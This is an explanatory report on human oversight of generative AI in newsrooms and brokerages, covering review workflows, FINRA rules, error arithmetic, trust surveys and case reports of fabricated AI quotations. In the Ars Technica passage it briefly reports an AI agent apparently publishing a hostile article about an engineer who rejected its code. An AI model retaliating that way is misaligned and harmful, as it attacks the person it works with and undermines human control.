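# Public trust and human oversight of generative AI in newsrooms and banks

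## What human review of AI output involves in a newsroom and in a bank

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or analysis on request. News organisations and financial firms mostly use one kind, the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Reporters use it to condense their articles and suggest headlines, financial advisers to write up client meetings, and analysts to go through company filings. Because the text sometimes contains mistakes, most of these organisations promise that a person checks it. The common name for this promise is "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means a person must approve or correct an AI output before the organisation uses or publishes it, but companies also apply it to looser arrangements.

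The promise of human review matters because readers and investors can rarely check the work themselves. A newspaper reader has not seen the reporter's notes, and few investors read the filing behind a research note.

### How a model summarises, and why fluent text can be wrong

To summarize a document, a language model takes in the document and an instruction, both split into words and pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. An early version of the summary tool at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, sent the full article to OpenAI's GPT-4 and put the resulting bullet points in an expandable box below the headline, according to WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. The procedure is the same for a company filing, but filings are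 long, so many tools first search for the relevant passages and give the model only those. For a client meeting, speech recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript, and any figure it transcribes wrongly becomes part of the text the model summarizes.

This procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the document. Training makes the sentence likely to be faithful, which is usually enough. But suppose a filing shows that operating profit fell from $14 million to $12 million. The false sentence "Operating profit rose to $14 million" has the same grammar, vocabulary and tone as the correct one, so someone who sees only the summary can't tell that it is wrong.

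A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source but presented as fact. *GenAI*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), defines it in nearly the same way. FINRA oversees US brokerages, including those owned by banks. The most common use of generative AI among its member firms is summarising and extracting information.

Models hallucinate partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a developer who tunes for high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Human feedback also teaches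 models to sound sure, because people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often models err, so it is consistent with a model that errs once in ten summaries or once in ten thousand. It applies more directly to questions that a model answers from memory than to summaries, where the facts are in the document. Newsroom experience suggests that errors in summaries are often more mundane.

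### From the source to the reader

The simplest path runs through Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and the paper does not currently let AI write them. Once a story is finished, a model produces a short version. The reporter checks that version, then an editor checks it, and then it goes to readers. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked the paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, what the checking costs. Vold estimated a few seconds to a couple of minutes for the reporter and another minute or two for the editor, against three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. (Trattner directs a research centre that the paper and its owner, Schibsted Media, help to fund, and nobody timed anything.)

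VG, which also belongs to Schibsted, runs an automatic check before people review the output. For each of its roughly 200 new articles a day, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second language model, called a model judge, then grades or rejects the suggestion. In October 2026 the judge rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Suggestions that pass go to the journalist and, depending on the newsroom, to an editor. The rejection rate gives little idea of how good the judge is, because it is unknown how many of the rejected suggestions were sound and how many faulty ones got through.

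Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the model missed what the reporter considers the main point, and "almost never" because of hallucinations. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests two explanations for the difference: a narrow task may produce fewer errors, or a checker who wrote the story may spot them faster. Another possible explanation is that Vold's estimate includes only the faults somebody noticed.

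Reuters uses an in-house tool, Fact Genie, to process company press releases, and can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds. It still requires journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication, according to Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*. A journalist who verifies one of those alerts has only a few seconds, enough to compare a number with the press release but little else. The BBC uses AI for slower work, such as writing bullet-point summaries and rewriting local stories in its house style, and publishes no AI-assisted story until a journalist has approved it. The paper draws on policies and other public documents, so it describes what these organisations require of their staff but doesn't establish whether staff comply.

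### From the source to the client

A bank's process for reviewing AI-written notes from client meetings looks similar at first to a newsroom's review process. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, an undated customer story from the company that supplied the models, describes a tool called Debrief. With the client's consent, the adviser records the Zoom call. The speech-recognition model Whisper and GPT-4 turn the recording into notes for the firm's client database and a draft follow-up message. The adviser reviews and adjusts both, then sends the message. Bank of America (2026) announced a comparable product for advisers at Merrill and its private bank, covering preparation material, summaries and next steps.

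Like the reporter in Bergen, the adviser was there and knows roughly what the summary should contain. The automatic part works differently from VG's. Before releasing Debrief, Morgan Stanley tested it on examples of different types of meeting to see whether it captured the important action items without adding errors. The bank also describes daily tests with a fixed set of sample questions. Such tests can show that the system has got worse since the day before, but they cannot stop an error in an individual client's note, so the adviser still has to catch it.

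A supervisor may not see an adviser's email until a week after it is sent, or may never see it. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a message that reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days counts as correspondence, and a firm does not have to approve each piece in advance. The firm can decide, based on risk, how much correspondence a supervisor reads, provided that it trains its staff and follows up.

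Research for a wider audience gets stricter review. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA mentioned regulatory filings and earnings-call transcripts as sources a model can use for information about a company. An analyst who uses a model this way still has to compare the summary with the filing before relying on it in a report. If the report goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must generally approve it before use. For research, a specially qualified Supervisory Analyst, the closest equivalent to an editor at a brokerage, can give that approval.

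### Every item, a sample, or afterwards

At Bergens Tidende and the BBC, a person must approve every item before it is used, and the same applies to most brokerage material aimed at a broad retail audience. In sampling review, people check only some outputs, often after use. Bank of America combines human sampling with a model that evaluates outputs, two partial checks that seem suited to large volumes. SIFMA's *Bank of America’s Hari Gopalkrishnan on AI, Innovation, and the Customer Experience* describes the human part as "human-in-the-loop sampling", but under the strict definition, an output that nobody looked at before use had no human in the loop.

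With review after publication, staff correct a text once it is already out, if a reader complains or a later check finds a problem. In August 2026 The New York Times was testing AI summaries in its search function on a small group of users. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), citing a Semafor report, wrote in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* that this was the newsroom's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor had checked before publication. The newspaper's union objected and wants its contract to require human control.

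FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed dropping the general requirement that a principal at a brokerage approve every retail communication before use. Firms would instead write procedures that reserve advance approval for riskier categories. FINRA's reasons include social media and the speed and volume of AI-generated text. A coalition of state regulators resisted the proposal and urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI and social media more closely, according to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026).

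Sampling is better than item-by-item approval for finding recurring errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects or blocks a single output, from systemic oversight, where people review many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system. A reporter who fixes the same kind of error every week may never mention it to anyone, while someone who reads a hundred summaries in a row will probably notice the pattern.

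### Who answers for an error

Under journalism's long-standing principle of editorial responsibility, a named person or the publisher must answer for whatever appears. The Guardian told Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi that its journalists are always accountable for their journalism, and it requires a senior editor's explicit permission for the limited uses of generative AI that it allows. If a false summary damages someone's reputation, the publisher may face a correction, a complaint or a lawsuit, and blaming the model is a weak defence. This is also why the Norwegian newsrooms put the automatic check first and the editor last.

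FINRA's *3110. Supervision* gives each member brokerage final responsibility for proper supervision and requires it to designate supervisors and write down its procedures. A supervisor who delegates the reading of correspondence remains responsible for it. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities unless the firm is too small, or they are too senior, for any other arrangement. An adviser's corrections to an AI draft are therefore useful but do not fulfil the firm's duty. The same rules apply when a firm uses AI, and FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine produced them. Its proposal to relax advance approval would leave that responsibility in place.

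### How many errors get through

Knowing who is responsible does not settle how many mistakes reach the reader or client. That depends on the catch rate, the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer or an automatic check detects. The errors left after all checks are the residual errors:

residual errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 1,000 summaries have an error rate of 5%, 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of those stops 40 and misses 10.

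If the reviewer reads only one summary in ten, chosen at random, about five of the 50 faulty ones will be among them. At the same 80% catch rate, the reviewer catches four, and 46 go out. A second full check by an editor who also catches 80% would cut the 10 errors left after a full first check to two, if those errors were no harder to see than the others. They probably are harder, and an editor who knows that the reporter has already looked may read faster.

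A more accurate model does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past review either. Suppose the error rate halves to 2.5%, and the reviewer, who now meets fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only 60% of them. Of 25 faulty summaries, the reviewer stops 15 and misses 10, the same number as before. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, lowers the catch rate even when a person opens every item and approves it in good faith.

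An organisation can therefore have a review that doesn't work, and its records will mostly show only that the review exists. FINRA requires evidence of correspondence review to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action on significant problems, and warns that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A firm can meet these requirements and still miss most of its errors. Gaube and colleagues set a harder standard, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

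Brokerage advertising shows that compulsory human approval can let many noncompliant communications through. A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms filed after first use and 4,501 that they filed before it. According to FINRA, 10% of the post-use filings and 24% of the pre-use filings were noncompliant, or roughly 18,000 in all. Firms in their first year of filing account for most of the failures in the pre-use group. The figures cover communications of every kind, whether or not AI was involved, and a noncompliant one may be unbalanced without being false. The share of bad drafts that principals catch is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they stopped.

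## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Readers and bank customers know even less than supervisors do about how many errors a review stops, but pollsters often ask for their opinions about AI. Surveys about news suggest that a human check makes people slightly more comfortable with AI-made articles. They are far more comfortable when a journalist does the work.

### Comfort with AI in news

Since 2024, researchers at Oxford and Copenhagen have run a yearly survey in which they ask directly about human oversight. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Respondents said how comfortable they were with news made in four ways. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat comfortable,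 averaged across the countries.

| How the news is made | Comfortable |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly by a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |

Comfort with AI-made news rises by nine percentage points when there is some human oversight, and by another 22 when a human leads and AI helps. The gap in comfort between AI-made and human-made news appears in all six countries and among most demographic groups, including young people, who are otherwise more relaxed about AI. The gap is especially wide in Denmark and the UK, and narrower in Japan and Argentina.

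Real products are hard to place in this table. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter's story belongs in the bottom row and the AI-written short version in the second row. The survey did not measure how readers feel about seeing both on one page.

Comfort also depends on the task. About 55% were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar and 53% with translation, compared with 41% for writing headlines, 30% for rewriting an article for different readers and 19% for an artificial presenter or author. The institute interprets this as people accepting AI more easily behind the scenes than in what they see themselves. This pattern doesn't closely match the risk of error, since a bad translation can change a fact just as a bad headline can.

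The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to its survey. YouGov questioned 18,921 people between 14 August and 28 September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). The share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI was again 12%. Santamato's *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (2026) reports that the share was 19% for news made with some human oversight. The fall from 21% to 19% means little because the institute does not treat differences of two points or less as meaningful, and the new countries may have shifted the average.

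In the original six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 34% to 51% in a year, with no sign that people became more comfortable with AI-made news. This suggests that familiarity with AI does not increase comfort with such news.

Respondents to the survey also compared news made mostly by AI "with some human oversight" with news made entirely by a journalist. Even with that oversight, those who expected the AI version to be less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to be more trustworthy, by 19 points in 2025 and 17 points in 2026. In both years, far more people expected AI to make news cheaper to produce than expected the opposite.

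### Whether people believe in the check

The promise of oversight may add so little partly because many people don't believe it. Only 33% of the 2025 respondents thought journalists "always" or "often" check AI output for accuracy and quality before publishing it. The share was 44% in Argentina, 42% in Japan and 25% in the UK.

The Reuters Institute points out that most respondents have no direct knowledge of newsrooms. Their answers seem to reflect their opinion of the press. Among people who strongly trust the news in their country, 57% believed that regular checking happens, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it.

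In Denmark, the share of people who believe journalists regularly check AI output rose by six points from 2024 to 2025. The institute thinks this may reflect Danish publishers' efforts to promote their responsible use of AI. The survey cannot show whether Danish journalists checked more carefully over that period.

Some 43% of respondents expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets will use AI, and 28% expected small ones. A newsroom with good reviewers therefore has some chance of persuading readers that it is better than its rivals. Promising a human check would not be enough, because its rivals make the same promise.

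### Trust in news and trust in chatbots

People who say they are uncomfortable with AI-made news might have reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as sympathy for journalists who could lose their jobs. Questions about trust address accuracy a little more directly. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) is a chapter of the Digital News Report, a separate annual survey that covers dozens of markets. In it, 37% of people said they trust most news most of the time, and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. In the UK, 6% trusted chatbots' answers, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

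These figures concern chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose answers reach users without an editor's review. They are a poor guide to how readers would judge a summary that a newspaper's staff had approved. They do suggest that news organisations start with an advantage, because the public's trust in news in general, though low, is higher than its trust in chatbots.

Among chatbot users, 44% trusted the news they get from these tools, compared with 17% of non-users. People may come to trust chatbots after finding that they work reasonably well, or those who already trusted them may have been more likely to start using them. Both explanations are probably partly right, but a survey that questions each person only once cannot separate them.

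### Banks and financial advice

Two British surveys on personal finance covered AI tools and access to staff, but not employees checking AI drafts. On 10 October 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,158 adults in Great Britain online. 19% were comfortable receiving AI-generated financial advice, 60% were uncomfortable, and the rest had no firm view. Only 15% agreed that AI-driven services from financial providers act in customers' best interests.

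In the same survey, 83% said that human support is important when they choose a provider, and 61% said they would be likely to switch if their current one removed human support and became fully digital. These answers are about access to human support and don't show whether respondents want people to review AI output. A bank could offer either without the other, for example by keeping all its call-centre staff but having nobody check its AI-written client notes.

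*AI Consumer Research*, an online survey by the consultancy Yonder for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, covered 5,026 people with an everyday bank account in April 2026. Asked to what extent "AI-enabled tools like ChatGPT etc." provide reliable financial information or advice, 26% of respondents called them completely or somewhat reliable. Among those who had used AI for their finances, 57% did.

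Yonder also asked what people trust these tools to do. Most trusted them to explain things clearly (57%) and to give useful guidance (53%). On the questions related to hallucination, only 20% trusted them to admit when they do not know something, and 16% to avoid giving misleading information. That seems a fair assessment of general-purpose chatbots, though people might trust a tool more if their own bank had tested it.

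Yonder tested how much control people want to keep by describing imaginary services with three levels of AI autonomy. At the first level, AI looks through the customer's accounts or policies and makes suggestions, and 36% said they would definitely or probably use it. At the second, AI can also act, for example by switching an insurance policy, but only if the customer approves each time, and 30% would use it. At the third, AI acts alone within rules the customer has set in advance, and 20% would use it. Willingness also fell among people who already use AI, from 48% at the first level to 28% at the third.

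The human in the loop at the second level is the customer, not a bank employee, so these figures do not measure how much people value review by staff. Each respondent also saw the three versions in order from least to most autonomous, and some may have rated the last one lower because they had just seen the other two. Showing each person only one version would have avoided this problem.

The most worrying result is that only 40% of people in Yonder's survey knew they would have no formal route to redress if they took investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and something went wrong. Another 21% thought they could use a protection that would not apply, such as a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the rest did not know. Among people who already use AI for personal finance, 41% made this mistake.

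### What a survey cannot measure

Most people are uneasy about AI in at least some roles but use it anyway. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), written by a co-author of the 2026 news survey, reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI. Only 21% said they use it because its information is more reliable than other sources. Yet 72% of those who used it for news trusted the answers.

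Someone who asks a chatbot about the news knows that a machine is answering, accepts the risk and can ask again. The same person may, without contradiction, expect more of a newspaper, partly because the newspaper charges for it. Because of this difference, a publisher can't use survey scores for comfort with AI to predict how many readers would leave if it introduced AI summaries. It would have to introduce them for some readers and count how many leave.

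People's accounts of their own checking also need to be read with care. In the FCA survey, between 62% and 80% of those who had used AI when shopping for a financial product, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other information. Between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have said they compared the advice because it sounds more responsible. The Reuters Institute gives the same warning about its own figures on how often people click through to sources, because memory is unreliable and respondents like to look sensible.

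A more basic limit is that the public cannot see what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose two newspapers use the same model, which gets 5% of its summaries wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty summaries at the first newspaper and 40% at the second, then 1% of all summaries go out with an error at the first and 3% at the second. If errors fall at random, a reader who sees 20 summaries a week has an 82% chance of seeing no errors at the first newspaper and a 54% chance at the second. More than half of the second newspaper's readers would see no errors that week, and the rest would have to recognise an error to learn anything from it.

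Even a reader who knew the published error rate could not infer from it how good the review was. A third newspaper might have a better model, wrong in 1% of summaries, and reviewers who catch none of the errors. Its readers would see the same number of errors as readers of the first.

Whether people trust an organisation is separate from whether it deserves their trust. Readers and customers base their trust on reputation, habit, convenience or the wording on a page. Whether an organisation deserves it depends on how many errors remain after its checks and what it does about them. A newspaper that finds its mistakes and prints corrections may look worse than one that never notices its own.

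Trust can also go with a mistaken sense of safety, in which case it is hard to call higher trust a success. Yonder compared people who use AI at least monthly by whether they trust it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Of those who did, 39% thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of those who did not.

### What labels do to readers

Organisations that want to be open about AI usually label the text, but many readers never notice the labels. In 2025, 19% of respondents across the six countries said they saw AI labels on news every day, ranging from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan, while 77% used news daily. In the 2026 survey, 24% recalled seeing a label in the previous week and 20% recalled seeing an AI summary in bullet points. According to ECO, about half had noticed no AI feature of any kind on a news site or app.

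When readers do notice a label, it can harm the publisher. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in *More Human or More AI* and report that a bare "AI-generated" label makes people less likely to believe a headline and less willing to share it, because they assume no human was involved. The label doesn't indicate whether the headline is true, so it can make people doubt accurate headlines as well as false ones. Other studies in the review found that labels can increase trust in a newsroom's processes. The difference may lie partly in the label's purpose, since some labels explain how the text was produced and others warn of possible harm.

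If readers rate AI text lower because they imagine it was produced without supervision, mentioning that an editor checked it should raise their ratings somewhat, though it is harder to say how much. The survey figures suggest a modest gain, since "some human oversight" added nine points of comfort in 2025 and seven in 2026, but respondents were judging a description rather than an actual article. A direct test would give the same article to three groups, one with no label, one with an AI label, and one with an AI label plus a sentence saying that an editor had checked the text. The test would be worth repeating with a mistake planted in the article, to see whether the sentence about the editor makes readers less alert.

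Kusters and colleagues tested ways of showing how much of an article came from a person and how much from AI. They first held design sessions with ten designers and specialists in human-computer interaction, who produced 69 ideas. The researchers used these ideas to build four prototypes: a written statement, a timeline organised by role, a timeline organised by task, and a chatbot that readers could question through a menu. Then 32 people tried all four in a laboratory, on articles that were either mostly human work or mostly AI work. The researchers tracked the participants' eye movements, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them.

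The written statement, the closest to what newsrooms use now, was the least effective at explaining how humans and AI worked together. The chatbot gave the most detail, and the timelines gave a clearer overview of the editorial steps. But both timelines also skewed readers' impressions. The role-based timeline made AI's contribution look larger in articles that were mostly human work, while the task-based timeline made human involvement look larger in articles that were mostly AI work.

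With 32 participants, the study is better evidence that the design matters than of how much it matters. Still, it suggests that more detail may not settle the issue. A publisher that relied heavily on AI could use the task-based timeline to make its work look more human without changing how that work is done. A timeline can also show that an editor reviewed the text, but not whether the editor caught any errors.

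### The case for disclosure

The simplest argument for disclosure is that readers want it. In the research that Kusters and colleagues review, people consistently ask to be told when AI has produced most of a news item with some human oversight. This includes text that a person has reviewed, which the EU's AI Act exempts from its labelling duty. Disclosure also lets readers choose to open the full article before relying on an AI summary.

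Leaving AI use unlabelled also has drawbacks. In the 2025 survey, about 15% of people said they always or often come across unlabelled stories that they suspect were produced with some help from AI. The share was about 10% in Japan and the European countries, 17% in the US and 30% in Argentina. Readers can't tell whether such suspicions are right, so they may suspect careful newsrooms that use no AI.

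However, if an AI label makes readers less likely to believe a story, a publisher that discloses its use of AI will lose some trust, while a competitor that uses the same tools without disclosing it loses none unless someone finds out. A publisher acting alone therefore has a reason to disclose as little as possible. The problem would be smaller if everyone had to disclose, because competitors using the same tools would carry the label too.

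A fall in trust is also not always harmful. If AI-written text contains more errors, readers are right to trust it less, and a label that removed their doubts would harm them. The loss of trust is unfair only if the labelled text is at least as accurate as the rest. Finding out which case applies requires measuring the errors that remain after review, and a "checked by an editor" label does not include that measurement.

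On balance, the case for telling readers about AI use is strong. The better disclosures will also describe what humans did, since a bare AI label misleads people into thinking no human was involved. But this only corrects beliefs about whether a review took place, and customers seem to want more than that. Yonder asked the FCA's respondents to pick up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for managing their money. The top three choices were clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%), a proven track record of accuracy and reliability (30%), and being able to opt out easily or speak to a human (22%). Human review of the output was not on the list, so how it would have ranked is unknown.

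An outside body could certify a track record. Kusters and colleagues cite work in which certification labels improved trust in both low-stakes and high-stakes settings. The value of such a label to readers and clients would depend on what the certifier had examined. A certifier who confirmed only that the organisation has a review procedure would be repeating the organisation's own promise, but one who had tested the reviewers with known errors could report the share they caught.

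## Case reports from newsrooms: published errors and where the checking failed

Without test results of that kind, outsiders learn how well newsrooms check AI output mainly from published errors. Some errors are published because nobody reviews the text, some because a reporter skips a required check, and some because reviewers miss them.

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A newspaper that prints unread pages needs someone to read them, and one whose reporters skip checks needs a way to enforce them. But if an editor reads a draft and still misses the mistake, another rule requiring review won't help.

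### Nobody reviewed the text

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list appeared in "Heat Index", a summer guide distributed with the Sunday paper and with The Philadelphia Inquirer (Fortune, 2025). The invented titles were attributed to real authors. According to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025), the first real book on the list was number eleven, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

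The Sun-Times had licensed the section from King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced the list with AI and had not checked it. King Features had relied on his work. It bans its writers from creating content with AI, and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, an executive at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that no one there had reviewed the section and that the company had not historically reviewed the inserts it bought. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* includes an email to the broadcaster NPR in which Buscaglia took the blame and wrote that the Sun-Times trusts the content it buys to be accurate.

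*The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, from Xataka On, reports that readers found the mistake and that their posts spread on the social network Bluesky on the Tuesday, two days after publication, prompting the paper to respond. The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition, but it remained in the printed copies. The paper also changed its policy. Licensed editorial material must now meet the paper's own standards and carry a label identifying it as third-party content, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases. However, a supplier can still promise to meet those standards without anyone at the newspaper reading the pages. Reading them would have helped here, since an editor could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes.

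In April 2026, Space Daily, a site owned by Brown Brothers Media, made an even more obvious mistake. It published an article whose first sentence was the model's reply to its instructions, beginning "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Anyone who read that sentence would have noticed the error, so presumably nobody read the article before it was published. Tobitt reports in a later edition of the list that, according to the company, human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication.

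### The rules required a check and the reporter skipped it

Most of the newsroom scandals in this group involve invented quotations, typically because a reporter used AI to find out what someone said. Language models are badly suited to this unless someone checks the result, because they can put quotation marks around an invented sentence as easily as around a real one.

The New York Times printed such a sentence on 14 April 2026, in an article about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, securing a majority government. The paper's Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find the latest public remarks by the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations from it. The article quoted Poilievre calling politicians who had defected to Carney's party "turncoats" and urging them to resign their seats. Poilievre had not said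 this, and the words were the tool's summary of his views. The article also gave the wrong month for the speech.

A reader noticed the next day. The reader had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the line, and asked the bureau chief on Bluesky where it came from, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026). The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publication, and said the delay was because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. The false quotation also ran in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

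The Times already required its journalists to vet the factual information that goes into any use of generative AI, and its editors to review what comes out. In the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times said the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". The reporter had a link to the video and could have watched it. An editor presumably read the article too, but an editor who sees only the finished text has little reason to doubt a quotation that sounds like the speaker, so the editor's review depended on the reporter's check.

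Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, raised the alarm about false quotations attributed to him in an article about him that the technology news site Ars Technica published on 13 February 2026. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published a hostile article about him. According to Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes*, the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, explained that he had first tried to use the model Claude to extract quotations from Shambaugh's website, but the site's code blocked it. Edwards then turned to ChatGPT, which made some up. Techdirt comments that copying and pasting the quotations would probably have been much faster.

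Ars removed the article 1 hour and 42 minutes after publishing it, according to the times in the retraction notice that MediaPost reprinted. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, the day the editor-in-chief's apology appeared. Futurism confirmed that the site dismissed Edwards later that month. Ars's policy required staff to label AI-generated material, but that rule could not have prevented this error, because a reporter who believes a tool has copied real quotations from a website has no reason to label them as AI-generated.

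Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the Irish arm of the Belgian publisher Mediahuis, repeatedly made a similar mistake while writing about the press and democracy as a fellow of the company. He asked AI tools to summarise reports and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. NRC, a Dutch newspaper that Mediahuis owns and Vandermeersch once edited, compared his blog posts with the publications they cited. In 15 of the 53 posts, it found quotations that were not in those publications. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements.

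The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports that Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch and took eight of his articles off the Irish Independent's website. He had held the fellowship for five months. The chief executive of Mediahuis said that the company had strict rules on AI, including human oversight, and that Vandermeersch had not followed them. According to *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a Dutch freelancer from outside the company had already contacted CJR about suspected AI errors in a Dutch write-up of one of its issues.

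In May 2026 the Danish daily Berlingske quoted three experts in an article about a report by Denmark's official economic advisers. The report compared two ways of keeping drinking water clean, purifying it and banning pesticide spraying. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, could not trace two of the experts. The third was a real researcher, but worked at a different university from the one named and had never spoken to Berlingske.

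The article also misquoted the report itself, an error that is much easier to miss. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), the advisers had written that purification would need to become very cheap to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty about both estimates". Berlingske's version kept the conclusion but left out the uncertainty, so a reader who had skimmed the report might well have accepted it.

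Berlingske's editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said that the reporter had used an internal AI tool in breach of the paper's guidelines (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*). The guidelines forbid using AI to write articles and require a journalist to rework whatever the tools produce. Jensen conceded that the reporter had clearly followed neither rule. The paper suspended the reporter and hired an outside consultant to review the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found small errors in four of them, none related to AI, and the reporter returned to work in June.

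The Norwegian news agency NTB had a similar failure in October 2025 with an article about telecoms company Telenor's annual security report. According to the AI Incident Database, the article contained five reportedly invented quotations and a "security director" who did not exist. Telenor alerted the agency, which withdrew the article the same morning, apologised for improper use of AI and began an internal review of its practices.

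Punishing the reporter was a common response. Cyca is sceptical of this, at least for freelancers, because dismissing one lets a publication show its commitment to standards without looking closely at its own processes. After the Poilievre error, the Times reminded its freelancers that they must not submit AI-generated material, even though the mistake had come from a bureau chief on its staff. (A spokesperson said the reminder had nothing to do with recent events.)

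The reporters would have caught every false quotation if they had followed the existing rules and compared each one with its source, which is the argument for leaving the rules alone. But a reporter in a hurry can easily break such a rule, and in these cases nobody stopped them before publication. Newsrooms could require reporters to attach the recording or document behind each quotation so that an editor could check a few. This would have exposed the false quotations at the Times and Ars Technica if an editor had checked them.

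### People checked the text and missed the error

CNET, a technology news site, provides the most useful numbers, although its test predates most of today's tools. In November 2022, its personal finance team started using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers. Editors generated an outline for each one, then expanded and edited the draft before publishing. The site had published 77 by January 2023, when critics found factual errors in one. The team then audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%), according to Tobitt.

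The best-known mistake was in an explainer on compound interest. In the example it gave, someone who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounded annually, earns $10,300 in the first year. The correct figure is $300:

interest = $10,000 × 0.03 = $300

balance = $10,000 + $300 = $10,300

The explainer had presented the balance as the interest, which made the return about 34 times too high. The mistake is easy to miss because an editor who multiplied $10,000 by 1.03 would get the same $10,300 and might move on. The sentence would have been correct with "have" in place of "earn". In the second year the saver earns 3% of $10,300, or $309, and the extra $9 is the effect of compounding that the article was supposed to explain.

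The audit also shows that the editors fully corrected at most 47% of the faulty drafts. That would be the rate if all 77 drafts had contained errors, since 41 stories still needed correcting and the other 36 did not. If fewer drafts had errors, the rate was lower. With 50 faulty drafts, for example, the editors would have fully corrected only nine, or 18%.

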